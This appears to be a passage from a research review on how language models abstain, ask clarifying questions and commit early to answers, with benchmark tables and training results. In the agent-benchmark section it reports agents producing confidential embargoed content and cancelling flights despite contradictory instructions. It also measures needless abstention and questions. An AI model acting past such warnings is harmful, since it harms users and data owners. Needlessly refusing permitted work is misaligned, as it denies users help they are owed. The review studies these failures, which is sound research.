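| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No unanswerable problems | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| No supervised examples | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |

The original model abstained on answerable questions twice as often as on unanswerable ones, so its "I don't know" was a misleading warning. With the full method, the model abstained far more often when it should have, and about four-fifths of those abstentions came with a correct explanation, which a stock phrase would not provide.

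The worry about stock phrases is still justified, because the version trained without supervised examples answered "I don't know" to unanswerable questions almost as often as the full version but could rarely explain what was wrong with them. The reward for explanations raised the share of correct explanations by only about five percentage points, which suggests that the model learned to explain mainly from the examples. Rewarding abstention can evidently change how often a model commits to an answer without making it much better at identifying what information is missing.

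Liang, Zhai and Kang stress that the full method improved accuracy over the original model. But it was 10 percentage points less accurate on answerable questions than the version trained without unanswerable problems, and it abstained needlessly on a fifth of answerable questions. Removing the penalty for needless abstention made the needless abstention much worse. A model that gives up guesses will lose some accuracy, because some of those guesses would have been right, but that much needless abstention would annoy most users.

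A model that has identified the missing y has done most of what is needed to ask for it, so this experiment is closer to clarifying questions than the others are. By design, however, it excludes requests that can be read in several ways.

### Leading models in late 2026

AI companies rarely publish enough about their rewards for anyone to repeat these experiments on leading models, but outsiders can compare how often the finished models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the factual test that penalises errors, lists what it calls a hallucination rate:

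wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It differs widely between developers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4 per cent, as does Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In late October 2026, Carbon's rate at high effort was 11 per cent, and the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), had a rate of 59 per cent in November.

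A model can have a high rate and still do well overall, because the rate is calculated only from the questions it doesn't get right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79 per cent right and a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 12 per cent wrong, out of the 21 per cent that it didn't get right, for a rate of roughly 57 per cent. Yet about 87 per cent of its definite answers were right. With a penalty of one point per error, the model scores better than it would by abstaining from every question. With a penalty of nine points, the same answers would average about −0.3 per question, which is worse than abstaining from every one.

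These scores are clearly better than those from 2025, when most models scored below zero. The low rates for Google's models show that a developer can build a highly capable model that seldom guesses at facts, but not which part of the training was responsible. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8 per cent, so a model doesn't need to know a lot to guess seldom.

The test concerns unknown facts and provides little evidence about ambiguity. The original *AA-Omniscience* used an automated process to write 6,000 questions that each had one clear meaning, so a model never had to detect a second reading or a missing detail.

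## Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

To ask a useful question, a model has to notice that a request is unclear and then ask about it instead of answering. Su and Cardie measured these two steps separately. They gave ten models the same 1,000 AmbigQA questions twice, once with an instruction to answer and once with an instruction to judge whether the question was ambiguous. Another model then sorted the answers by whether they contained a clarifying question. These are the percentages when the models had no Wikipedia passages to draw on:

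| Model | Ambiguous questions: judged ambiguous | Clear questions: judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions: asked | Clear questions: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
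| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5 per cent of them. Seven answered more than 95 per cent, and the other three answered between 86 and 93 per cent.

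The first column overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because a model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it cannot tell them from clear ones. GPT-4o called 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 62 per cent of the clear ones. The gap between the first two columns is a better measure. It is about 24 percentage points for the best two models and less than 5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and both Qwen models. The prompt may have encouraged overprediction, since it described the model as an expert on ambiguity and included an instruction to list interpretations. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones.

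The prompt also made asking less likely because it requested an answer. A reply that covered both readings, such as "Holloway in 1967 and Johansson in 2016", would have counted as a plain answer even though it doesn't choose between the films, so the share of answers is an upper limit on premature closure. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

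Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46 to 55 per cent and made most of them ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent. GPT-4o's rate of recognising ambiguity also fell, from 80 to 62 per cent. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. That looks like seizing, although a passage may also make one answer much more probable.

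Sometimes a model mentions missing information while solving a problem. *Pause or Fabricate?* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about a woman who earns $3 an hour, or double at weekends, and works five hours each weekday, but whose weekend hours aren't given. A small Qwen model wrote that it needed to know them, then assumed four hours each weekend day and answered $123. In preliminary tests, more than 47 per cent of the text in such responses came after the first expression of doubt. Some of these expressions may be only a manner of writing, because "we need to know" is also a common way to begin a solution, but in the wage problem the model correctly identified the missing fact.

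### Why a rater might prefer an answer to a question

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues explain how preference training could produce this behaviour even if every rater were careful. A rater compares two replies to an unclear request, one that answers it and one that asks a question. The answer looks more helpful because the rater never sees the better answer that the question might have led to. The rater also didn't write the request, so they may not realise that the answer misinterprets it. A reward model trained on such choices will undervalue questions.

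Herlihy and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but they found many requests to which it could apply. In a sample of 600 from a public collection of chatbot conversations, their classifier marked more than 23 per cent as lacking an important detail. For example, one person asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming the city. GPT-4 usually answered such requests directly.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, had the same suspicion about raters and proposed a different way to label replies. Each rater answers the model's question, sees the reply that follows, and only then judges whether the conversation gave them what they wanted. In an invented example, ten people ask about "football", and six mean the American game. An answer about American football satisfies at most six people. If the model asks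 which sport they mean and then answers nine of the ten correctly, the question is rated above the direct answer. If both satisfy the same number of people, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

They tested this with simulated users on AmbigQA. Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters first learned to ask a question every time. The researchers then trained each model further to prefer better questions, using one of two sources of preferences: an existing reward model built from single-turn comparisons, or the outcomes for the simulated users. The scores below combine how many of a model's final answers were right with how many of the valid answers it found:

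| Model | Before preference training | Single-turn reward model | Outcome after the user's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model was evidently bad at judging which question to ask. But all these models always asked a question, so the experiment doesn't show that single-turn preferences favour answers over questions.

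Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the models that could choose between asking and answering. Training on outcomes raised the share of questions on which the Llama 2 version asked from 12 to 56 per cent. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for asking equally often but at random. It did better at answering directly when a question was clear and it knew the answer. The training therefore taught the model to ask, but taught it little about which questions people consider ambiguous.

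### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to longer conversations. Their reward for a finished conversation is

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement,

where the middle term charges for the text that the user has to read and write, λ sets how heavy that charge is, and another model scores engagement. To score a single reply, they simulate several ways the conversation could continue from it and average the results.

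One of their examples shows how much the scoring method matters. A simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, none of which the user requested. The other asks what the user wants. A model that scored only immediate helpfulness gave the code a higher score. Scoring only task success gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Scoring that took the next two or three turns into account strongly favoured the question. Herlihy and colleagues described this mechanism, although this is only one example and a model rather than a person judged helpfulness.

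Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way on coding conversations but tested it on questions about a passage of text. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training. It answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent, so needless questions became nearly three times as common. But the gap between its asking rates on ambiguous and clear questions grew from about 7 percentage points to 25, so it hadn't simply learned to ask about everything.

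The engagement score might reward questions even when they achieve nothing. To test whether looking ahead mattered, the researchers also trained a model on the same three components without simulated future turns. This model did worse on document editing, so the engagement score can't explain the whole gain.

### Clarifying questions before and after preference training

Few studies measure whether ordinary preference training makes models ask fewer questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. The researchers took 300 human conversations from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each turn of the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the same history. They then counted three things speakers do to establish that they understand each other: ask clarifying questions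 ("Oh, like a head girl?"), ask follow-up questions ("Are you happy about the new position?") and acknowledge what was said ("I see").

The model's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely to contain one of these. Teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6 per cent. It never asked one in the other two settings.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces this behaviour, but their comparison of two versions of a Mistral model on the emotional-support conversations gave more mixed results. After preference training, follow-up questions fell from 20.0 to 16.0 per cent of messages, while acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 per cent. Clarifying questions went from 0.47 to 0.93 per cent, compared with 3.05 per cent for human supporters. The changes in both kinds of question are within the margin of error.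 Follow-up questions also keep a conversation going without necessarily resolving an ambiguity, so a decline in them is weak evidence of premature closure.

So clarifying questions were already rare before preference training began. This fits the Tülu 3 results, in which abstention on questions with missing context fell most sharply during supervised fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't support the idea that single-turn preferences suppress clarifying questions, though the idea remains plausible.

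Shaikh and colleagues also changed the prompt to encourage these behaviours. GPT-3.5's follow-up questions rose from 11 to 42 per cent of its messages, above the human rate of 28 per cent. Its clarifying questions rose only to 1.2 per cent, and they were no more likely than chance to appear where people had asked for clarification.

### Agents that act first

A user can often correct a wrong answer in a chat, but an agent that guesses wrong may have cancelled a flight before the user notices. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task is the same except for one change that should make the agent stop, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or conflicting records. An agent passes only if it acts in the first task and stops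 in the second, so always acting and always refusing both score zero.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 per cent. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the tasks that called for action and stopped correctly on only 59.1 per cent of the others. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping than at acting. These models are all older than the current leading ones but much newer than most of those in Su and Cardie's study.

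The models found ambiguous instructions harder than missing details. Averaging the published scores gives a pass rate of 39 per cent for ambiguous instructions and 51 per cent for missing details. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 33 and 69 per cent. This is a little surprising, because nothing in a request signals a missing detail, but the software an agent uses may do so. An agent that lacks a date may discover the problem when it reaches the date field in a booking form, but no field reveals that an instruction has a second meaning.

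Agents also went ahead after seeing a reason to stop. Some problems emerged only during the task, and in 74 per cent of the failures on these, the warning had already appeared in a tool's output. The agents may not always have noticed it, but some mentioned the warning and carried on. GPT-5.4 noted that a document was marked confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

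Higher stakes did not make the agents noticeably more careful. They stopped correctly on 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8 per cent of those that only required a report. An agent that considered how much harm a mistake could do should have stopped more readily on the tasks that changed something.

Liu and colleagues count either a refusal or a clarifying question as a correct stop, so these scores don't show how often agents ask. They do show that models don't automatically get better at stopping as they get better at tasks. Newer Claude models improved at stopping by 13 percentage points and newer Gemini models by 22, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

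### Training that rewards asking

Developers can reward models directly for asking questions, and the results depend heavily on how they do it. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed details from exam questions and listed what was missing. During training, a judge model played the user and revealed a detail only if the model asked for it. The reward was 1 for a question that covered every missing detail, 0.8 for one that covered some, −0.8 for an irrelevant question, and −2 for answering before the final turn.

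On new questions with missing details, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way got 61.5 per cent right, up from 33.2 per cent. It obtained all the missing details before answering in 68 per cent of cases, up from 21 per cent.

Part of that gain probably came from the model getting better at answering. The same training raised its accuracy from 65 to 94 per cent on complete medical exam questions, which left nothing to ask about, and questions from the same exam made up a quarter of the test. Some of the removed details also can't have mattered much, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 57 per cent right while obtaining all the missing details only 12 per cent of the time.

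The model also asked more needless questions. The share of conversations in which it kept asking after it had every missing detail rose from 0.3 to 3 per cent on the main test and from 0.5 to 10 per cent on a set of maths problems. On a separate test of everyday tasks, the share of clear tasks that it handled without a question fell from 100 to 62.5 per cent, though all the scores on this test are consistent with only 8 clear tasks, in which case the drop is three tasks. The increase in needless questions makes sense because, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, every training request was missing some detail, so the model had no practice at recognising when a question was unnecessary.

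Qiu and colleagues avoided this by making half of their training problems complete. On an incomplete problem, reporting the gap immediately earned 0.3, and each failed attempt before that halved the reward. The model then received the missing fact and could earn another 0.7 for the right answer. On a complete problem, a right answer earned 1 and a needless request cost 2. The table compares this training with simpler methods on grade-school maths problems that lacked a fact, in per cent:

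| Version | Qwen2.5 1.5B: gap found | Qwen2.5 1.5B: solved | Qwen2.5 3B: gap found | Qwen2.5 3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.6 | 1.8 | 28.0 | 20.6 |
| Prompt warns of missing facts | 45.7 | 21.0 | 81.5 | 54.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.6 | 31.6 | 90.3 | 62.7 |
| Reward for finding gaps | 90.8 | 61.6 | 88.0 | 73.5 |

A warning in the prompt produced most of the larger model's improvement in finding gaps, so the model must already have been able to find many of them. This supports the idea that models detect more gaps than they act on. The smaller model gained much more from training.

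There was no sign of a loss on complete problems. The smaller model's accuracy on standard grade-school maths rose from 52.0 to 69.7 per cent. In a mixed test, 96 per cent of the gaps it reported were real, about the same as before training. The reward strongly discouraged needless requests. A model that would find the gap after one failed attempt gains only 0.15 by reporting it immediately, and it loses 2 if there is no gap. Reporting first therefore pays only when the chance of a gap is above

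2 / (2 + 0.15) ≈ 93 per cent.

This threshold is so high because a wrong early answer during training only led to an instruction to try again, whereas a real user may act on a wrong answer. The method also required little skill in asking questions, because the model only had to write "insufficient information" and the simulated environment supplied exactly the fact it needed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give a partial answer, refuse to answer or not know the answer.

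Choosing a good question is a separate skill. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point whenever its question drew out a detail they had hidden from a professional writing task. GPT-4o then wrote the document from the resulting conversation. These documents scored 0.50 on average when the untrained Qwen 7B model asked the questions and 0.65 when the trained one did. Training the same model to imitate sample conversations instead lowered the score to 0.46. The experiment did not penalise questions, so it taught the model what to ask but gave it no reason to stop asking.

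### When answering first is better

Questions take up users' time, and people notice unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with a prompt to ask questions, or their trained version. People using the trained version spent 10.4 per cent less time than those using the original and 15.6 per cent less than those using the prompted one. People therefore spent about 6 per cent more time with the prompted assistant than with the original, which asked fewer questions. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over."

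The study also required at least eight turns of conversation, so nobody could accept a good first draft and leave. That requirement favours an assistant that asks questions, and the time savings may not apply to short requests.

A model can also avoid asking a question by answering every reading of a request, but this can make the answer long. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes responded to unclear requests with long answers that tried to cover every case. They count reading such an answer as a burden on the user, just like answering questions.

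Stating an assumption is often a good compromise. A question always interrupts the user, whereas a stated assumption requires another message only when it is wrong. But the assumption has to be specific. In the word-splitting example, the code came with only a general note that the user might need to adjust it, so the user couldn't tell from the note what the model had assumed.

A stated assumption also helps only if the user reads it before anything depends on it. If an agent cancels a flight and only then explains which rebooking it assumed was possible, the traveller has already lost their seat. The agent should check or ask before it cancels.

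## Committing to an answer before the reasoning is finished

A model that reasons in writing before it answers could settle on an answer at once and then write an argument for it, instead of using the reasoning to reach the answer. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, call this premature confidence. It is the closest counterpart to human seizing that researchers have measured in language models, although the measurements show only when a model settles and don't explain why.

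### Interrupting the reasoning

Gai and colleagues record the final answer a model gives after it finishes reasoning. They then cut the reasoning off at eleven points, from 0 to 100 per cent of its length, and make the model answer immediately, several times at each point. They treat the share of these forced answers that match the final answer as the model's confidence at that point. The eleven shares, in order, form a trajectory.

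In one example, the share of forced answers that match the model's final answer rises from 12 per cent before any reasoning to 99 per cent, so the reasoning evidently led the model to that answer. In another example, the share is at least 92 per cent at every point, including before any reasoning. In that question, which comes from the commonsense dataset CSQA, James thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and the model had to choose which ideas he might not like. Its final answer was "manual".

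Gai and colleagues also present this as a case of faulty reasoning, because the model wrote that James would probably favour a different option, "control model". But the question asks what he would dislike, so his favouring that option is a good reason to reject it. They also give a clearer example, in which a model was asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It reasoned that murder leads to jail rather than preventing it, and then answered "go to jail".

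Trajectories are sorted by the rank correlation between confidence and position in the reasoning. The correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every step and about 0 if it shows no trend, and anything below 0.4 counts as premature. This test is crude because it can miss early commitment. A trajectory that rises steadily from 92 to 99 per cent would pass with a score of 1, although the model had its answer from the start. One that jumps to certainty within the first tenth of the reasoning and stays there would also pass, with a score of 0.5. A second measure, which compares early confidence with late confidence, sorted more than 87 per cent of cases the same way, so most results probably don't depend on the choice of measure.

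### Early commitment and flawed reasoning

The researchers applied the probe to two 32-billion-parameter models on four benchmarks. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini break each piece of reasoning into single statements and check each statement against the question and the earlier statements. The average numbers of flaws were:

| Benchmark | Premature | Confidence builds |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
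| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law-school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (long puzzles such as murder mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Gai and colleagues say that premature confidence "strongly predicts" flawed reasoning. That is fair for CSQA and perhaps for the LSAT, but the gaps on the other two datasets are only about a tenth, and at some cut-offs on MuSR the premature cases were flawed less often than the others. The CSQA gap also appears among correct answers. With the cut-off at 0.5, 12.5 per cent of the premature cases with correct answers contained a flaw, compared with 3.7 per cent of the others. These correlations can't show that committing early caused the flaws, because a confusing question might produce both an erratic trajectory and bad reasoning.

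### What rewarding the final answer does

Gai and colleagues studied how the pattern develops by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 467, 55 and 524 make 936 as (467 + 524) − 55. The model received the usual right-or-wrong reward.

At some points in training, the model had stopped reasoning and wrote only an equation. When the researchers told one such version to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, and its reasoning contained 169 flaws. A version that normally wrote out its reasoning solved 98 and had 2 flaws. More than half of the first version's trajectories counted as premature, compared with about a quarter of the second's. The unfamiliar instruction may explain part of this contrast, since training had led the first version away from writing explanations.

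They conclude that rewarding final answers amplifies premature confidence. But they compare versions of the model from during training and give no figures for premature confidence before and after it. They also found that larger base models commit earlier before any such training, so reward can't be the only cause.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did make the before-and-after comparison in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size separately on each of 40 tasks. They measured reliance on reasoning as the average change in the probability of the final answer when the reasoning is cut short, so a score near 0 means that the model had effectively decided before it began reasoning. Reliance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. The claim about amplification therefore holds for about half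 of these tasks. Reliance rose on Countdown, which Gai and colleagues had used to support the claim. However, Yu and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to reason.

Gai and colleagues' theory allows for such differences. They propose that two forces determine how prematurely confident a model becomes. The first, "reasoning utility", is how much accuracy a model gains on a task by really reasoning. They estimate it by training one copy of the model to build confidence gradually and another to commit early, then comparing their accuracy. The second, "reasoning accessibility", is how readily the model produces gradual reasoning early in training.

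They compared two pairs of Countdown tasks. In the pair with similar utility, the model ended up less prematurely confident on the task with higher accessibility, and in the pair with similar accessibility, it ended up less so on the task with higher utility. Two pairs are thin evidence, but the theory offers a sensible explanation of why hard problems can produce more early commitment even though they need more thought. If a model almost never reasons its way to a solution, the reward has little successful reasoning to strengthen, just as it had few examples to strengthen in the small models that hardly ever said "I don't know".

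Yu and colleagues' results fit this account. After training, the model tended to rely on its reasoning on the same tasks where it had done so before. On tasks where the trained model's reasoning had little influence on its answer and was too unclear for another model to follow, a copy trained to answer directly scored about 5 percentage points higher than the one trained to reason. Answering immediately was therefore not premature for that model on those tasks, because its reasoning did not help.

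Better reasoning would have helped, however. On eight tasks of this kind, such as rotating a grid of numbers, the researchers had the model imitate some of o3-mini's reasoning before the reward training began. Reliance rose to about 0.4 with 64 or more examples, but fell to 0.05 with none. Accuracy reached 50 to 63 per cent with the larger sets of examples, instead of about 30. Without the examples, the model had no better method available, and reward strengthened its habit of answering at once.

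Differences between kinds of training also suggest that reward is not the only cause. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models often used their reasoning to justify an answer they already had, while models that had learned reasoning through imitation often changed their answers. Other reasoning models did some of each.

### A reward for confidence that builds

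Gai and colleagues then changed the reward. In the usual method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score A for how much better it did than the others. They adjust this score to

A − η(0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀),

where c₂₀ is the share of forced answers that are correct after 20 per cent of the reasoning, and so on, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The weights sum to zero. If nine in ten forced answers are correct at every point, the bracket is 0 and the score stays the same. If the share climbs evenly from 0 to 1, the bracket is −0.7, so the attempt gains 0.7η. A flat trajectory loses nothing in absolute terms, but it misses a bonus that rising ones get.

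On a hard version of Countdown, with four numbers up to 30 and targets up to 100, the model solved 61.1 per cent of problems after this training, compared with 19.1 per cent after ordinary training. Its reasoning was flawed in 45.5 per cent of solutions, compared with 93.5 per cent after ordinary training. On an easier version, it solved 81.4 per cent of problems, compared with 79.2 per cent. Gains on science questions ranged from 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points across three model sizes.

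The jump on hard Countdown may have come partly from the ordinary training run getting stuck. With 128 attempts at each problem, the ordinarily trained model solved only 24 per cent, so it must have produced much the same answers each time. The other model solved 81 per cent with the same number of attempts.

A larger difficulty is that the training version of the probe measures agreement with the correct answer, because that is easier to check than agreement with the model's own final answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) treats the two separately, since a model's preference can become stable whether or not it is right. Under the training measure, an attempt that never finds the correct answer stays at zero and looks the same as one that had it from the start.

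This affects the evidence that the new reward made the model commit later. Lower values of the bracket mean a steeper rise, and on hard Countdown its average was −0.018 after ordinary training and −0.298 after the new training. But the ordinarily trained model failed four-fifths of the problems, and most of those failures would count as 0. If all failures counted as 0, the averages for solved problems would be about −0.09 and −0.49. The difference is still large after this rough correction, so the new reward probably did change how the model reached its correct answers.

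The model also gets extra help from the correct answer, because a wrong attempt can earn credit if some of its forced answers along the way were right. When Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to correct attempts, the gain on hard Countdown was 24 percentage points instead of 42. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on giving credit to wrong attempts.

Yu and colleagues tried a similar bonus for relying on the reasoning. The bonus increased reliance, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward, so getting a model to commit later does not reliably make it more accurate.

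### When early certainty is harmless

Settling early on easy questions often does no harm, because further thought isn't worth the effort. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it reasoned. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the classifier predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with at least 90 per cent confidence at every step in 215 of 522 responses. On the harder GPQA questions, its accuracy started near chance and improved gradually as the model reasoned.

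Stopping R1 as soon as the classifier reached 95 per cent confidence kept 97 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU and cut the text it generated by 68 per cent. When R1 settled early, it was usually because it already knew the answer. Its remarks about reconsidering or noticing a mistake usually appeared in responses where the classifier was less confident, so they reflected at least some real uncertainty.

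Models can also settle early on questions that do require reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) left out every problem that a model could solve without reasoning. Confidence in the final answer still tended to jump in a single sentence, long before the end of the reasoning. The jump came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through for a Gemma 4 model, depending on the benchmark, and 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) similarly reports that 32 to 67 per cent of the reasoning on hard benchmarks came after the model last changed its answer.

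Scalena and colleagues tested how much the text after the jump mattered by altering a fifth of the numbers in it. The answer of gpt-oss-20b stayed the same 95 per cent of the time. When they removed that text and altered a fifth of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same only 61 per cent of the time. The comparison is a little uneven, because in the first test the model could still read the unaltered text before the jump. Before the jump, models often became fairly confident in one answer and then dropped it for another. A person who solved a problem and then checked the solution would show much the same trajectory without seizing.

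Models do not commit early on every task. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 5 per cent of the answers that a model eventually got right were available after its first step. The paper also identifies a problem for forced-answer probes. A model that reads finished reasoning tends to copy any answer stated in it instead of following the steps. If the reasoning mentions a tentative answer, the model may repeat that answer when forced to give one, and so look more committed than it was.

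Cutting text short can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making reasoning look more helpful than it is. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested a model on a question about how to get to a car wash, where the right answer depends on the car getting there too. In a first run, reasoning seemed to reduce the rate of wrong answers to between 45 and 95 per cent, depending on the wording. But the model had often hit a length limit before it could answer. With a higher limit, the rate was 85 to 100 per cent, no better than without reasoning. In one response, the model indirectly raised the question of getting the car there, never resolved it, and recommended walking.

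The car-wash question is close to ambiguous, since the model has to notice an unstated condition. The other tasks supply all the necessary information and have one right answer, so the only alternative to committing early is to think longer. Thinking longer may not help with an ambiguous request. In the *Jungle Book* example, a model could reason at length about the cast of the 2016 film and never consider the 1967 one. Its trajectory would rise as Gai and colleagues want, but the model would still have settled prematurely on one reading.

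### Agents whose runs converge early

An agent's first search can determine what it reads next and so what it concludes. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for signs of early commitment by running the same agent, built on Llama 3.1 70B, ten times on each of 100 questions. At each step, they compared the model's internal activity across the ten runs. The more similar this activity was at the fourth step, the less the runs varied in total length (correlation −0.35). The same pattern appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

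Much of this is because runs that find the same documents have similar internal activity and behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in length better than internal activity did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once the researchers controlled for text similarity, the link between internal activity and variation in length disappeared. There was also no link on the hard questions, where early commitment would matter most.

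The measure also doesn't distinguish good early decisions from bad ones. Internal similarity averaged 0.90 on questions that the agent usually got right and 0.93 on those where it usually gave the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Mehta and Datta therefore say that they detect stability, not premature commitment. Runs varied less when the agent was told to commit to one strategy than when it was given neutral filler text of the same length, but the instruction didn't make the agent more accurate.

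*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of early decisions within a single run. A model's internal activity predicted whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning then often justified the new decision. Early internal activity can therefore shape both what a model does and the reasons it gives, though the original decision to use a tool may often have been good.

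### Answering and abstaining inside the network

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining before a model writes anything. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers compute

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token).

The abstaining tokens are 17 words that often begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and every other token counts as answering. The model leans toward answering if Δ is zero or more. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of Δ matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6 per cent of the time.

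Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had some information about which were which. They still leaned toward answering about 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

To find which parts of the network produce this lean, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. The parts whose gates resisted the pressure make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which is typically about 5 per cent of the network.

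A model processes its input through a stack of layers, and the parts that promote answering tended to sit in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a lean toward answering builds up first and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it. When they greatly amplified the parts that promote answering, the models almost never leaned toward abstaining on answerable questions. But even when they amplified the parts that promote abstaining a thousandfold, the models still leaned toward answering some unanswerable questions.

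This resembles seizing followed by a weak correction, but "early" here means in the earlier layers of a single processing step, not at an earlier stage of written reasoning. The parts' roles are also less distinct than their names suggest. Removing the parts that promote answering mostly switched models from abstaining to answering, apparently because those parts also help separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

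The models also did not lean toward answering overall. They leaned toward abstaining on 32 per cent of the answerable questions, a mistake at least as common as the opposite one. The main problem seems to be that they make poor use of the information they have. A small classifier that read the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the sign of Δ, and cut needless abstentions from 32 to 13 per cent.

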